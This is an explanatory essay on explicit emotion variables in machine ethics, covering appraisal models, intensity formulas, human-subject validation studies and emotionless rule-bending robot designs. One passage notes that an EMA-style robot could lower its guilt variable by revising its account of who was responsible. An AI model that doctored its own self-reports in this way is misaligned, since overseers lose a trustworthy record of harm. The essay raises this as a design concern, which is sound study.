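# Explicit emotion variables in machine ethics: do they make moral agents safer or more brittle?

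## What is an affect variable, and how can one govern a rule?

Machine ethics is the study and building of machines that apply moral rules or values to their own actions. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish it from computer ethics, which studies what people do with their computers. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 48 systems in the literature that someone had built or had described in enough detail to build.

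Some machine ethics designs contain an affect variable, a stored number that stands for an emotion or mood, such as guilt or compassion, and influences what the system does, even if only what it reports. In these systems, a guilt of 0.7 is a quantity in memory, like a battery level, and the term "affect variable" doesn't imply that the system feels anything. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define their subject as the technical integration of emotion states into a system's representations and decisions, and add that this does not directly imply that the system feels emotions as people do. The philosopher James Moor separates explicit ethical agents, which use ethical knowledge or reasoning when they decide, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, he advises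 aiming for explicit agents and leaving the question of full ones open.

### A closed bedroom door

An elderly woman might tell the care robot in her home not to enter her bedroom. If the robot later hears a heavy thud from behind the closed bedroom door and then silence, it can wait, call through the door, phone a carer or go in.

Ramanayake and Nallur simulated a very similar case in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, using robots with no affect variable. A monitoring robot waited outside a bathroom after the resident had ordered it not to follow. When the resident didn't come out, a robot that treated the order as unbreakable stayed outside. A robot that added up the pros and cons went in at step 271, about two and a quarter hours into the run at 30 seconds a step. A robot that could bend the rule, drawing on a store of cases with expert opinions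 attached, went in at step 43, after about 21 minutes. But the rule-bending robot also intruded unnecessarily when the resident was just slow, taking 20 minutes instead of the usual 10.

The robot's choice at the bedroom door depends first on how its designer wrote the rule. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the machine may never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. A designer can make a rule soft by giving it a weight. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) represents each norm as a pair ⟨*w*, *φ*⟩, where *φ* is a logical formula about what must hold over time and *w* is a positive number giving the norm's importance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the norm protecting privacy has a weight of 3 and the norm against leaving an injured person unaided has a weight of 10. A robot that multiplies 10 by the chance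 of injury and compares the result with 3 will go in once it estimates that chance at above 30 per cent.

Designers can also spell out the exceptions to a rule. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot opens the curtains on request. If the user is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), an assistive robot may call for emergency support after a fall only if the person assents or a higher-priority trigger applies, such as a smoke alarm. An unconscious person cannot assent, so their rescue would depend on whether somebody had foreseen that case and added a trigger for it.

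Allen and colleagues had this weakness in mind when they wrote of a "bounded morality", which is inoffensive as long as events stay within what the designers predicted. In *Immune Moral Models?*, Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021) give the example of an eldercare robot that cannot tell whether its patient is asleep or unconscious. They consider a written exception (enter after ten minutes without movement) but reject it as a general remedy, because nobody can list every situation that would need one. They want machines that can judge when to break a rule for a patient's good, as human health care professionals sometimes do.

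The difficulty persists in more capable models. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested current frontier models as household robots in 750 scored episodes of simulated domestic life. The models tended to do worse when they had to carry out a request within safety constraints and household rules.

### From an event to a number

An affect variable is another way to make a rule depend on circumstances. The idea draws on appraisal theories in psychology, which hold that emotions arise when people judge an event against their goals, standards and expectations. Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, reviews what triggers each emotion in people. They feel guilt when they judge that they have caused someone harm, loss or distress, and they feel it most strongly when the harm also threatens their relationship with the victim. They feel compassion when they perceive someone else's suffering.

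A program can imitate the sequence. The robot registers the thud and the silence, checks them against a stored goal (the resident is well), and computes an intensity, the strength of the emotion at that moment. It adds this to any compassion left over from before, lets the total fade with time, and keeps it between the lowest and highest values the designer allows. Published formulas differ considerably in how they convert the judgement into an intensity.

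Haidt lists the usual components of an emotion as an eliciting event, a facial expression, a change in the body, a felt experience and a tendency to act. An affect variable records only the emotion's strength. Guilt gives people an urge to apologise and make amends, but a guilt value of 0.7 has no effect on a program until somebody writes code that uses it. The designer has to decide separately what raises the number and how it affects the program's behaviour, and nothing in psychology settles the second decision.

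We also can't tell from a variable's name whether a machine has gained anything. An affect variable changes with events, whereas a weight normally stays where the designer set it, but many numbers without emotional names change with events too. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their robot a wellbeing score that falls the longer the resident is out of its sight. If they inverted the score, renamed it "worry", and adjusted the code that reads it to match, the robot would behave exactly as before. A fair comparison between agents with and without emotions therefore has to look at what their numbers do.

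### Four roles for the same number

In the most cautious arrangement, the variable can remove options but never add them. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, takes this approach to guilt in *Moral Emotions for Robots*. His ethical adaptor, a component for simulated military robots, raises a guilt variable after unexpectedly high damage and changes the robot's behaviour to make a repetition less likely. The care-home robot could work the same way. Last week it walked in on the woman while she was dressing and upset her, so its guilt rose past the value at which it loses permission to open closed doors. Tonight it can only call out or phone, even if a written exception would otherwise have let it in. Taking options from an armed robot will usually reduce harm, but here it stops the robot from rescuing the woman.

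In a second role, the variable shifts a threshold. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the robot goes in when its estimated chance of injury is above 0.8, and that the thud and silence together put the estimate at 0.6. With compassion at zero, it stays outside. If compassion is 0.5 and each 0.1 of compassion lowers the threshold by 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.55 and the robot opens the door. The thud has then counted twice, as evidence of injury and as a cause of compassion.

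Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, use a moving threshold in a simulated robot that must decide whether to obey risky commands:

*τ* = clip(*τ*₀ + *c*_trust(1 − trust) + *c*_val(1 − *v*), 0, 1)

Here *τ*₀ is a starting value of 0.5, *v* is how positive the human partner's mood is, the two *c* terms set how much trust and mood matter, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Low trust or a bad mood raises *τ*, which the authors intend to make refusal more likely. The mood in the formula is a prediction about the person, and the authors state that it is not the robot's own emotion.

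Permission goes further than moving a threshold, because the emotion itself becomes the reason for rule deviation, which means acting against a rule the robot would normally follow. Once compassion passes 0.7, for example, the robot may disregard the order to stay out, whatever its estimate of injury. The curtain rule already works this way, but it uses the user's distress instead of the robot's compassion. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) found in *Noe* that simulated agents complied with social norms more, not less, when they first considered the emotions that would follow from keeping or breaking them. This also improved the welfare of the simulated society. It is hard to say how far the finding applies to one robot outside one door, since there is no society of other agents there to respond.

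Finally, the number may only report to people. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, define "mechanical guilt" as a running total of norm violations:

*G* = Σ *γᵗD*ₜ

*D*ₜ is the weighted size of the violations at step *t*, and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. A separate filter corrects the robot's actions, while the total gives human overseers something to audit. At the bedroom door the robot would enter or stay out on other grounds, and a carer would see the jump in guilt the next morning and ask about it. Even this modest role needs care. If *γ* is 0.99, a violation at step 300 adds only about a twentieth of what the same violation would have added at the start, so a carer who read nothing but the total could overlook a late intrusion. (That is arithmetic from the formula, not a finding of the paper.)

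One variable can fill several of these roles. For example, a compassion score that lowers a threshold may also appear on the carer's screen. Li and colleagues argue that emotion variables improve transparency and trust only when people can observe them, such as when the system logs and reports them as it makes a decision.

### Why designers wanted emotions

The case for emotions starts with humans. Haidt sorts the moral emotions into four families: those that involve condemning others (contempt, anger and disgust), those that concern oneself (shame, embarrassment and guilt), those that respond to suffering (compassion), and those that respond to goodness in others (gratitude and elevation). An emotion counts as more moral the more easily it arises when one's own interests are not at stake, and the more it moves people to help others or uphold the social order. Haidt contrasts humans with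 an imaginary creature that cares only for itself, which would hold back where it expected punishment but feel no guilt over a harm that only it knew about. A capacity like guilt could appeal to an engineer designing a care robot, because the robot spends much of its day alone with one frail person and nobody watching.

Allen and colleagues brought this thought into machine ethics. They contrasted the Stoic view that emotions are irrelevant and dangerous to correct ethical decisions with newer work on emotional intelligence, which holds that rational behaviour needs emotional input. Arkin cites the passage for the claim that a truly ethical autonomous agent may require emotions at some level, and hopes to extend the work on guilt to compassion and empathy in elder care, to preserve people's dignity. Allen and colleagues were more tentative, saying that only trying to build such agents will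 show how close one can get to ethical behaviour without emotions. Wallach (2007) later suggested that the need for emotions may depend largely on the machine's purpose. This seems right, since a robot that sorts parcels, for example, has little need for compassion.

The opposing view is much older. Aristotle, whom Haidt quotes, compared anger to a hasty servant who runs off before hearing the whole order. A robot that bursts into a bedroom at the first thud would make the same mistake. Emotion is also partial. Haidt says people feel compassion and guilt most strongly towards kin and others close to them, so a robot in a care home that copied these emotions faithfully might do more for a favourite resident than for a newcomer. Li and colleagues collect modern objections, including that an emotional module adds complexity and may not help with the task. They cite an assembly experiment in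 which people found an emotionally expressive robot more personable but took significantly longer to finish. Arkin has a broader worry, that giving machines artificial emotions deliberately encourages people to become attached to them.

Haidt leaves open whether emotion is subordinate to moral reasoning, controls it or works alongside it. For a designer, the argument has a wider gap because the evidence concerns people, whose emotions have all the components that a single number leaves out. The evidence gives a reason to try affect variables, but much less reason to expect them to work better than a well-chosen weight or a written exception.

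### What would count as safer, and as more brittle

A safer robot does less harm, but a robot at the bedroom door can do harm whether or not it enters. It may leave an injured woman on the floor if it stays out, or humiliate a healthy one if it goes in. Kuzmenko and Shvai similarly count both blind obedience and excessive refusal as failures when they score their simulated robots. If an affect variable prevents intrusions only by keeping the robot out of every room, it hasn't made the robot safer by this standard.

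Safety also depends on predictability, which is how well people can tell in advance, by judgment or by proof, what the system will do. A carer should know before a fall whether the robot would go in. A hard constraint makes the robot very predictable but still leaves the woman on the floor, so a predictable system does not necessarily keep harm low. The remaining requirement is oversight, people's ability to see, understand and correct what the system does. If the robot enters when it shouldn't, carers should be able to find out that its compassion variable was at 0.72, correct the cause, and check that the correction lasts.

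A brittle system behaves well in expected cases and badly after a small change in inputs, parameters or code. One can test for brittleness by making such changes on purpose, for example by making the thud slightly quieter, starting the evening with compassion at 0.1 instead of zero, or lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.65 so that the robot can no longer reach the 0.7 it needs to enter. The robot is brittle if a change that a sensible person would think trivial causes it to do harm. A sudden switch from waiting to entering does not prove brittleness, since any threshold produces one somewhere.

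Both tests need a comparison, and the fairest is the same robot with the variable removed or held constant, facing the same falls and false alarms.

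## How do appraisal models turn events into emotion numbers, and do the numbers match people?

Most designers who want an affect variable take the psychology from an appraisal theory, very often the one that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, known as the OCC model after their initials. According to Marsella, Gratch and Petta, in *Computational Models of Emotion*, many systems use OCC's definitions of 22 emotions, each a particular combination of judgements. These definitions suit programmers because a program can make judgements but has no body. Ortony, Clore and Collins, in *The cognitive structure of emotions*, don't use bodily feelings, behaviour or facial expressions to tell emotions apart, because these depend too much on how intense the emotion is.

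### Events, actions and objects

In the OCC model, an agent judges events against its goals, actions against its standards, and objects against its tastes. A desirable event produces joy and an undesirable one distress. The prospect of an event produces hope or fear. Hope later turns into satisfaction or disappointment, and fear into relief or the feeling of having one's fears confirmed. What happens to other people can produce pity, resentment, gloating or gladness on their behalf. The agent's own actions produce pride or shame, other people's actions produce admiration or reproach, and objects produce liking or dislike.

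Four emotions combine a judgement about an action with a judgement about its outcome. Remorse, for example, combines shame at one's own action with distress at its outcome, and gratification combines pride with joy. The other two, gratitude and anger, concern someone else's action.

OCC's 22 emotion labels include neither guilt nor compassion. Guilt falls somewhere under shame and remorse, and compassion under pity. Anyone building a guilt variable on OCC therefore has to decide at the start whether guilt requires the robot to have caused a bad outcome (remorse) or only to have done something wrong (shame).

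The strength of an emotion depends first on how desirable the event was, how praiseworthy the action, or how appealing the object. Some further variables affect every emotion: how real the situation seems, how close it feels, how unexpected it was, and how aroused the agent already is. Others affect only some, such as likelihood for hope and fear, or how far someone deserved their misfortune for pity. Together they give the emotion a "potential", which the agent compares with a threshold:

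intensity = potential − threshold, if the potential is above the threshold; otherwise 0

A minor annoyance may produce no emotion because it falls below the threshold for registering one. This threshold can vary with the person and the moment, and someone in a good mood needs a bigger setback before they feel distress. It is separate from the threshold at which an emotion changes what a robot does. A robot can have both, with one for registering remorse and a higher one for acting on it.

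OCC doesn't fix the function that combines the variables into a potential. Whoever writes the program has to supply it.

### A broken promise in numbers

Suppose the woman in the bedroom had made her care robot promise to stay out. The figures are invented and range from 0 to 1, and every emotion has a threshold of 0.2.

The robot hears the thud and estimates the chance of injury at 0.6. It rates the undesirability of an injury at 0.9. If it multiplies the two, its fear has a potential of 0.54 and an intensity of 0.34. It opens the door, finds her swaying after a stumble, and steadies her before she falls. The injury it feared hasn't happened, so relief replaces fear.

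The robot must also judge its own conduct. Stopping the fall was desirable (0.9) and praiseworthy (0.8). Breaking the promise was blameworthy (0.5), and the woman's mild upset at being seen half-dressed was undesirable (0.3). The robot now has the inputs for both gratification and remorse, and needs a rule for combining them.

| | Potential if averaged | Intensity | Potential if multiplied | Intensity |
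|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratification (0.9 and 0.8) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Remorse (0.3 and 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |

When one appraisal score is zero and the rest are positive, averaging the scores gives a remorse value above zero, but multiplying them gives zero. If a designer programs two robots to apologise whenever remorse is above zero, only the one that averages will apologise. The theory permits either formula, so two robots that use the same facts and values can behave differently because of one line of code.

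The designer must also decide how to handle two emotions at once. Marsella and colleagues note that appraisal theorists have said little about how separate appraisals combine into an overall state. Subtracting remorse from gratification would leave the robot gratified, with no reason to apologise. Keeping the two separate seems closer to how a decent person would react, glad they went in and still sorry about the promise. But the designer would then need another rule to determine which number governs which behaviour.

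### What later systems added

FLAME, which Magy Seif El-Nasr, John Yen and Thomas Ioerger published in 2000, builds on OCC and calculates an event's desirability with fuzzy logic, whose rules apply by degrees instead of having sharp cut-offs. For example, a rule might be that an event is highly desirable if it has a very good effect on a goal and the goal is extremely important. If the first condition holds to degree 0.7 and the second to degree 0.9, the rule applies to degree 0.7, the lower of the two. The system then blends the conclusions of all the rules that apply into a single number.

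FLAME's agents also learn which events tend to follow others, associate objects with past emotions, and learn from people's reactions which actions please them. A care robot built this way could learn from being scolded how much blame to assign to opening a closed door, so a designer wouldn't need to set the value at 0.5. But it would learn what angers this particular woman, which isn't always what wrongs her.

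EMA (Emotion and Adaptation), by Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella, focuses on how emotions change from moment to moment. To show why this is needed, Marsella and Gratch (2014), in *Computationally Modeling Human Emotion*, describe a dove flying in through an open window while they were recording actors. One actor looked startled, backed away, and got ready to hit the bird with her umbrella, then turned to rescue it when it got caught in a colleague's hair. Marsella and Gratch say she went from flight to fight to helping in about 2.6 seconds.

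To keep up with changes like this, EMA stores the agent's current beliefs, desires, plans and probabilities, and attaches a set of appraisals to each proposition. The appraisals record how desirable and likely the proposition is, whether the agent could have expected it, who deserves the credit or blame, and whether the agent or anyone else can change it. EMA updates them automatically whenever a belief changes. If the woman called out that she was fine and the robot believed her, its fear would fall at once instead of slowly fading.

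EMA also covers coping, which is how an agent responds to its own emotion. When the agent judges that it has control over the situation, it prefers to plan or act. When neither it nor anyone else seems able to change things, it turns to distancing, resignation or wishful thinking. After the broken promise, an EMA agent might apologise to make amends, or it might shift the blame. Marsella and Gratch describe how a virtual human under stress can relieve its guilt by changing its beliefs about who was responsible.

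This describes people fairly well, but the same behavior would be alarming in a care robot. A guilt variable is useful for oversight only if it reflects the harm the robot has done, and a robot running EMA could lower it by revising its account of events. Marsella and Gratch admit that EMA needs better limits on how coping alters beliefs, and suggest that models meant to inform intelligent systems might leave out some of these seemingly irrational human habits.

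### Moods and fading

Several systems track a mood as well as individual emotions. An emotion is about something, such as a broken promise, whereas a mood sums up how things have been going. EMA's mood is a running average of appraised events. It adjusts the intensity of each new appraisal, so it can change which appraisal the agent responds to. FLAME's mood is either positive or negative. Patrick Gebhard's ALMA, a toolkit for developers, places both the current emotion and the mood in a three-dimensional space of pleasure, arousal and dominance.

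If a robot has a mood, small upsets during the day can affect what it does in the evening, and it becomes harder to find out why the robot acted as it did. Marsella and colleagues point out that a system which merges its emotions into a general state must either keep a link from each emotion to its cause or work out the cause afterwards, perhaps wrongly. Their examples are EM, a system for characters in interactive stories, which keeps the links, and WASABI, a later model for virtual agents, which breaks them.

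Emotions also have to fade. FLAME multiplies each emotion by a constant at the end of every cycle:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *φ* · *e*(*t*)

It uses separate constants for positive and negative emotions, so that the positive ones fade sooner. FearNot!, a virtual drama about bullying for schoolchildren, uses an exponential curve instead:

*I*(*t*) = *I*(*t*₀) · *e*^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))

Here *t*₀ is the moment the emotion arose, *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and a larger *b* means faster fading. The two formulas give the same curve, because multiplying by a fixed *φ* at every step is exponential decay. With *b* at 0.1 per minute, the robot's remorse of 0.2 would halve in about seven minutes, and a carer who looked at the screen the next morning would see a value close to zero. FLAME's constant applies per cycle, so a faster processor that ran twice as many cycles a minute would make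 every emotion fade twice as fast unless someone changed *φ*.

### Rival formulas for the same emotion

By 2009 there were enough of these systems to compare. Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, collected the formulas that different systems used for intensity and sorted most of them into four families. In their simplest form they depend on *U*, how much an outcome matters to the agent, and *P*, how likely it is:

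- Expected utility: hope = *U* × *P*. EMA and FearNot! use this for hope.
- Expectation change: hope = *U* × Δ*P*, where Δ*P* is how much the probability has just risen. PEACTIDM, a model built on a general theory of cognition, works in a similar way.
- Threshold: the emotion appears only when the probability passes some value. EMA has no joy until the good outcome is certain.
- Additive: hope = *U* + *P*. FLAME adds the two, and so does a system named Cathexis.

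The choice of formula can even determine whether an emotion grows or shrinks. Suppose the care robot is waiting for news of the woman after a bad fall, and her chance of a full recovery rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.9. With *U* at 1, a robot that calculates hope from expected utility has a hope of 0.8 after the first update and 0.9 after the second. If the robot instead calculates hope from the change in her chance of recovery, its hope falls from 0.3 to 0.1, although the second update was also good news.

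FLAME's actual rule for hope is odder than its family suggests:

hope = 1.7 × √*P* − 0.7 × *U*

When the chance of success is 0.64, an outcome worth 0.5 gives a hope of 1.01, but an outcome worth 1 gives only 0.66. The more the agent wants something, the less it hopes for it. The likely reason lies in the formula that inspired FLAME's rule, which Donald Price and colleagues had derived from people's reports in 1985:

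intensity = 1.7 × √(*U* × *P*) − 0.7 × *U*

The published psychological formula has *U* inside the square root as well. For the same two outcomes it gives 0.61 and 0.66, so hope rises slightly with desire. The program omitted that *U*, and its result was close to the opposite of common sense. (This comparison is arithmetic on the two formulas, not a finding of the study.)

### Battleship, with a hidden camera

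Gratch, Marsella and colleagues then tested the formulas on people. They recruited 107 adults in the Los Angeles area and analysed the answers of 101. The participants played Battleship, a board game in which players try to sink each other's hidden ships. Each player thought the opponent was another volunteer, but the opponent worked for the experimenters. The opponent watched the player's board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses, so the experimenters could decide who won.

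The players rated their hope, fear, joy, sadness and anger from 0 to 100 at three points: at the start, when one side had lost three of its four ships, and at the end. They also rated how much they wanted to win and how likely they thought they were to win. The researchers divided them into four groups by how much they wanted to win, and fitted each formula to the groups' average ratings. A fit of 1 would be perfect, and the researchers counted anything above 0.7 as good.

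| Family | Joy | Sadness | Hope | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Additive | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Expectation change | worse than guessing the mean | worse | worse | worse |
| Threshold | worse than guessing the mean | worse | worse | worse |

The specific formulas from FLAME and from Price and colleagues also did worse than guessing the mean. Expected utility won for all four emotions, though for joy and sadness it needed some bending. The best fits were:

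joy = 1.41 × *U*^0.83 × *P*^1.54 + 2.37

sadness = 0.60 × *U*^0.82 × (1 − *P*)^3.06 + 2.32

With an exponent of about 3, sadness stays low until defeat is nearly certain. At even odds, the part that depends on probability is only about an eighth of its full size. The curve therefore lies between plain expected utility and a threshold. The raw changes in joy and sadness during the game also fitted a threshold.

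The result deserves some caution. The formulas had to match group averages, which smooth out the differences between people, so a fit of 0.93 doesn't mean they could predict one player's hope that well. Gratch and Marsella had also built EMA themselves, one of only two systems consistent with the data. The study tried to vary the stakes by describing the money as something to win or something to lose, but this had almost no effect on what players reported. Expectation-change formulas have also done well in other studies, where people learn the outcome of a gamble in a single step. Gratch, Marsella and colleagues suggest that such formulas fail in a longer game because it isn't clear whether to measure the change from the start, the last ship sunk or the last move.

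For machine ethics, the larger limitation is in the list of emotions. Nobody in the study rated guilt, shame or compassion.

The winning formula for hope and fear multiplies importance by probability. The robot with weighted norms made the same calculation at the bedroom door without calling it an emotion, so it is unclear what hope and fear add to a machine. If affect variables contribute anything of their own, it probably has to come from what expected utility leaves out, such as fading, mood and coping.

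### Does the past leave a trace?

In *The Appraisal Equivalence Hypothesis*, Gratch, Cheng and Marsella later tested the idea that two situations produce the same emotions if people appraise them in the same way, whatever happened before. They rigged two games so that every player began level, took the lead, and then lost it. Forty-nine people played Battleship, and 78 played MouseWars, a computer game in which two people try to move a mouse to opposite corners of a board by spinning a wheel and clicking as fast as they can. EMA predicted that hope and joy would rise with the lead, fall when it disappeared, and end up where they had started.

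Broadly, they did. In Battleship, hope rose by 10 points out of 100 and then fell by 16. In MouseWars, it rose by 8 and then fell by about the same amount. Joy followed the same pattern, although one of its two changes in each game narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither emotion differed significantly between the start, when the game was level, and the point when it was level again after the lead was lost.

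If emotions linger as they do in FLAME, or build up into a mood, we might expect players to report some leftover disappointment. Their reports showed no clear sign of it. This is weak evidence against lingering, because samples this small could miss a moderate effect, and players of a short game may recover faster than someone who has broken a promise. But it doesn't support the parts of an affect variable that would distinguish it from expected utility.

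The players also overestimated their chances of winning. The true odds were even both at the start and after the lost lead, but the players' average estimates were 62 to 67 per cent at the start and 56 to 61 per cent later. Winning also became more important to them, rising from 59 to 75 in Battleship. The researchers suggest that these two shifts may have cancelled out, so the emotions looked unchanged. If so, a machine that used the true odds in the same formula would match people partly by luck. The researchers had also switched off EMA's coping for these predictions, because the model was too loosely specified to give exact figures for it.

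### Guilt is the hard case

The evidence so far concerns how strong an emotion is. In *The Cognitive Emotion Process*, Israel (2020) examined whether a set of judgements identifies the right emotion, using 6,591 emotional episodes that people had described in an online questionnaire over eight years. Each person recalled an event, chose one or two labels from a list of 13 emotions, and answered questions about how they had judged the event. The answers covered 16 dimensions from psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory, including how pleasant and urgent the event was and whether it met the person's own standards.

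Israel's program builds a typical profile for each emotion by averaging the answers of everyone who chose that label. It then compares a new set of answers with each profile:

*s*ᵢ = 1 − Σⱼ[*w*ⱼ(*p*ᵢⱼ − *a*ⱼ)]² / Σⱼ*w*ⱼ²

Here *a*ⱼ is the person's answer on dimension *j*, *p*ᵢⱼ is the typical answer for emotion *i*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that dimension. The program picks the emotion with the highest similarity *s*. Israel tried different weights, fitting them on half of the episodes and testing them on the other half.

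| Method | Correct overall | Correct when it guessed guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses in proportion to frequency | 17.9% | 6.9% |
| Weights from Scherer's theory | 27.1% | 7.1% |
| Equal weights | 37.1% | 15.3% |
| 16 weights fitted to the data | 40.2% | 15.5% |
| 208 weights, a separate set for each emotion | 43.2% | 15.7% |
| Random forest (a general machine-learning method) | 52.3% | 32.7% |

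People's judgements clearly carry information about their emotions, since every method beat chance. But the weights experts proposed did worse than no weights, and for guilt they barely beat random guessing. The theory's profiles of guilt and shame also correlated poorly with those in the data (0.07 and 0.06), while its profile of fear correlated fairly well (0.73). Fear seems much easier to specify from theory than guilt and shame, the emotions a moral machine would most need.

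Some of the 13 labels are near-synonyms, such as fear and anxiety. When Israel grouped the labels into four families, equal weights gave the right family 74 per cent of the time. Guilt was fairly rare in the data, which makes any method look worse at detecting it. People also recalled their emotions and judgements together, so their memory of one may have influenced their memory of the other.

Israel advises against reading much into the fitted weights, because many came out differently each time the program searched for the best set, which is also a reason not to put them in a robot. The random forest did better than any set of weights, perhaps because it can account for how judgements interact. For example, causing a loss may matter to guilt only if one could have foreseen it, and a weighted sum of separate differences cannot express that.

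### "Ad hoc", and the replies

Ojha, Vitale and Williams (2021), in *Computational Emotion Models*, reviewed two decades of such systems and argued that implementations end up ad hoc because appraisal theories agree that judgements affect the intensity of emotions, but the literature offers no general way to compute intensity from judgements. In the broken-promise example, a remorse of 0.2 means different things in a robot that averages and a robot that multiplies. A rule tuned on the first robot could therefore fail on the second, even if both variables are labelled "remorse, after OCC".

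The gap exists even though researchers have suggested many variables. In *Variables Influencing the Intensity of Simulated Affective States*, Elliott and Siegle looked for variables that would explain changes in emotional intensity in the Affective Reasoner, a simulation with 24 categories of emotion. Gratch, Marsella and colleagues counted 22 such variables in Elliott's model but found no explicit description of how the system used them.

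One reply is to write the theories down more exactly. Broekens and DeGroot, in *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal*, argue that appraisal theories lack the detail a programmer needs, which makes it hard to tell whether a program implements its theory correctly. Broekens and colleagues went on to split the process into three functions: one from the world to what the agent perceives, one from perceptions to appraisals, and one from appraisals to emotional responses. Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues, in *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, recommend this approach and illustrate it with a tiny theory of hope:

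hope = *b* × *d*, if 0 < *b* < 1 and *d* > 0; otherwise 0

Here *b* is how strongly the agent believes that something will happen, and *d* is how much it desires it. Fear is the same product, with the sign removed, for something the agent wants to avoid. The conditions settle questions that an informal account can leave open, such as whether one can still hope for something that is certain. (By this definition one cannot, although the winners at Battleship went on reporting some hope.)

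Stating a rule formally helps people find mistakes, and might have exposed the missing symbol in FLAME's rule, but it doesn't make the choice of function less arbitrary. Reisenzein and colleagues present their two laws only as possible versions of more general ones. Much of the other formal work they describe uses logic to state the conditions under which emotions arise, including all 22 emotions in OCC. A designer could use this to decide when the robot should have remorse, but not how much.

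Marsella and colleagues propose dividing systems into shared parts that separately work out the appraisals, choose the emotion, set its intensity, and determine its effects. Researchers can then replace one part and leave the rest alone, which is how the Battleship study could compare intensity formulas from such different systems. This seems the most practical of the replies, because it lets experiments test design choices that had been vaguely criticized as ad hoc. They concede that the parts may depend on one another, so a formula that performs best when tested alone could still do badly inside a particular system.

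Better documentation would also help, and would take very little effort. When Gratch, Marsella and colleagues tried to classify FLAME, they couldn't tell from the published papers whether it combined values by adding or multiplying, and had to ask El-Nasr. An inspector investigating a care robot's behaviour ten years after its release might have nobody to ask. The developer would need to publish the combining function, thresholds, decay constants and cycle length.

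Arguably, a machine's emotions don't need to match people's. EM's designer didn't claim that its formulas were realistic, because the system was meant for entertainment. A guilt variable could likewise be a useful control signal without resembling any human emotion. But a designer who doesn't try to match human emotions can't cite human psychology as evidence that the variable will work, and has to test the machine to show that it does.

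Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 studies in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* and still list finding reliable methods for computing appraisal variables among the main challenges. They also found no comprehensive dataset that connects emotions with the events and judgements behind them. Some researchers now replace the formulas with a system that learns from records of conversations which emotion follows which event. That may predict people better, as the random forest did, but it gives up the short, readable formula that made affect variables easy to inspect.

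## How do moral agents without emotions decide when to break a rule?

A robot without emotions can make the decision at the bedroom door in at least four ways. It can check each action against a list of constraints, simulate each action's consequences, weigh several duties, or rank its reasons for acting. Researchers have built working versions of all four, though mostly in simulations and small laboratory arenas. An affect variable is worth adding only if it improves on these methods.

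### Checking constraints

Arkin's ethical adaptor, which has a guilt variable, works alongside an ethical governor that has no emotions. The governor checks each action that the robot's control software proposes and blocks forbidden ones before they reach the motors or weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes a prototype for simulated armed drones.

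The governor first turns sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as that the target is near a medical facility. If the drone has authorisation to use lethal force, the governor then works through a fixed sequence:

1. It confirms that the software has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
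3. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires an attack, it blocks the attack as well.
4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. If it finds no proportionate option, the drone doesn't fire.

In one test, loosely modelled on a real event, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Its control software proposed firing, as it did whenever it identified an enemy. The governor had a rule against attacking targets near cultural landmarks, which included the cemetery, so it blocked the attack and sent the human commander the reason.

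The sequence worked as designed, but the rule that protected the mourners covered cemeteries, not funerals. If the soldiers had held the service in an open field, this rule would not have applied and the decision would have depended on the other checks. The governor also relies on accurate identification of targets, which Arkin and colleagues assume but admit was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

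A governor of this kind can override a command to act, but nothing can override its prohibitions. If one of them is "do not enter the bedroom", the care robot stays out without checking whether it has an obligation to help.

### Simulating the consequences

A robot can predict what would follow from each action and choose the one with the best predicted outcome, instead of consulting a list. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, gave this ability to a NAO, a small humanoid robot. A second NAO stood in for a human. Both walked around a small arena with two tables, one of which the experimenters had declared dangerous.

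About once a second, the robot guesses from the human's gaze which table they are heading for. It considers up to five places it could go itself: the two tables and three points along the human's path. For each, it simulates where both of them would end up and how safe they would be there:

safety = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the distance from the danger in metres. The robot then scores the action. If the human's predicted safety is above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it is obeying an order, and the order can shift the score further. If the human's predicted safety is 0.75 or less, the score is that number. The robot can disobey in this second case because the order and its own safety no longer affect the score.

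The same code produced four behaviours. With no order and nobody in danger, the robot stayed away from the dangerous table. When the human ordered it to go there, it went. When the human walked towards the danger, it stepped into their path, even though this took it closer to the danger than the human was. In the last experiment, the human ordered it to the safe table and then walked towards the dangerous one. The robot ignored the order until it had stopped the human, then went to the safe table.

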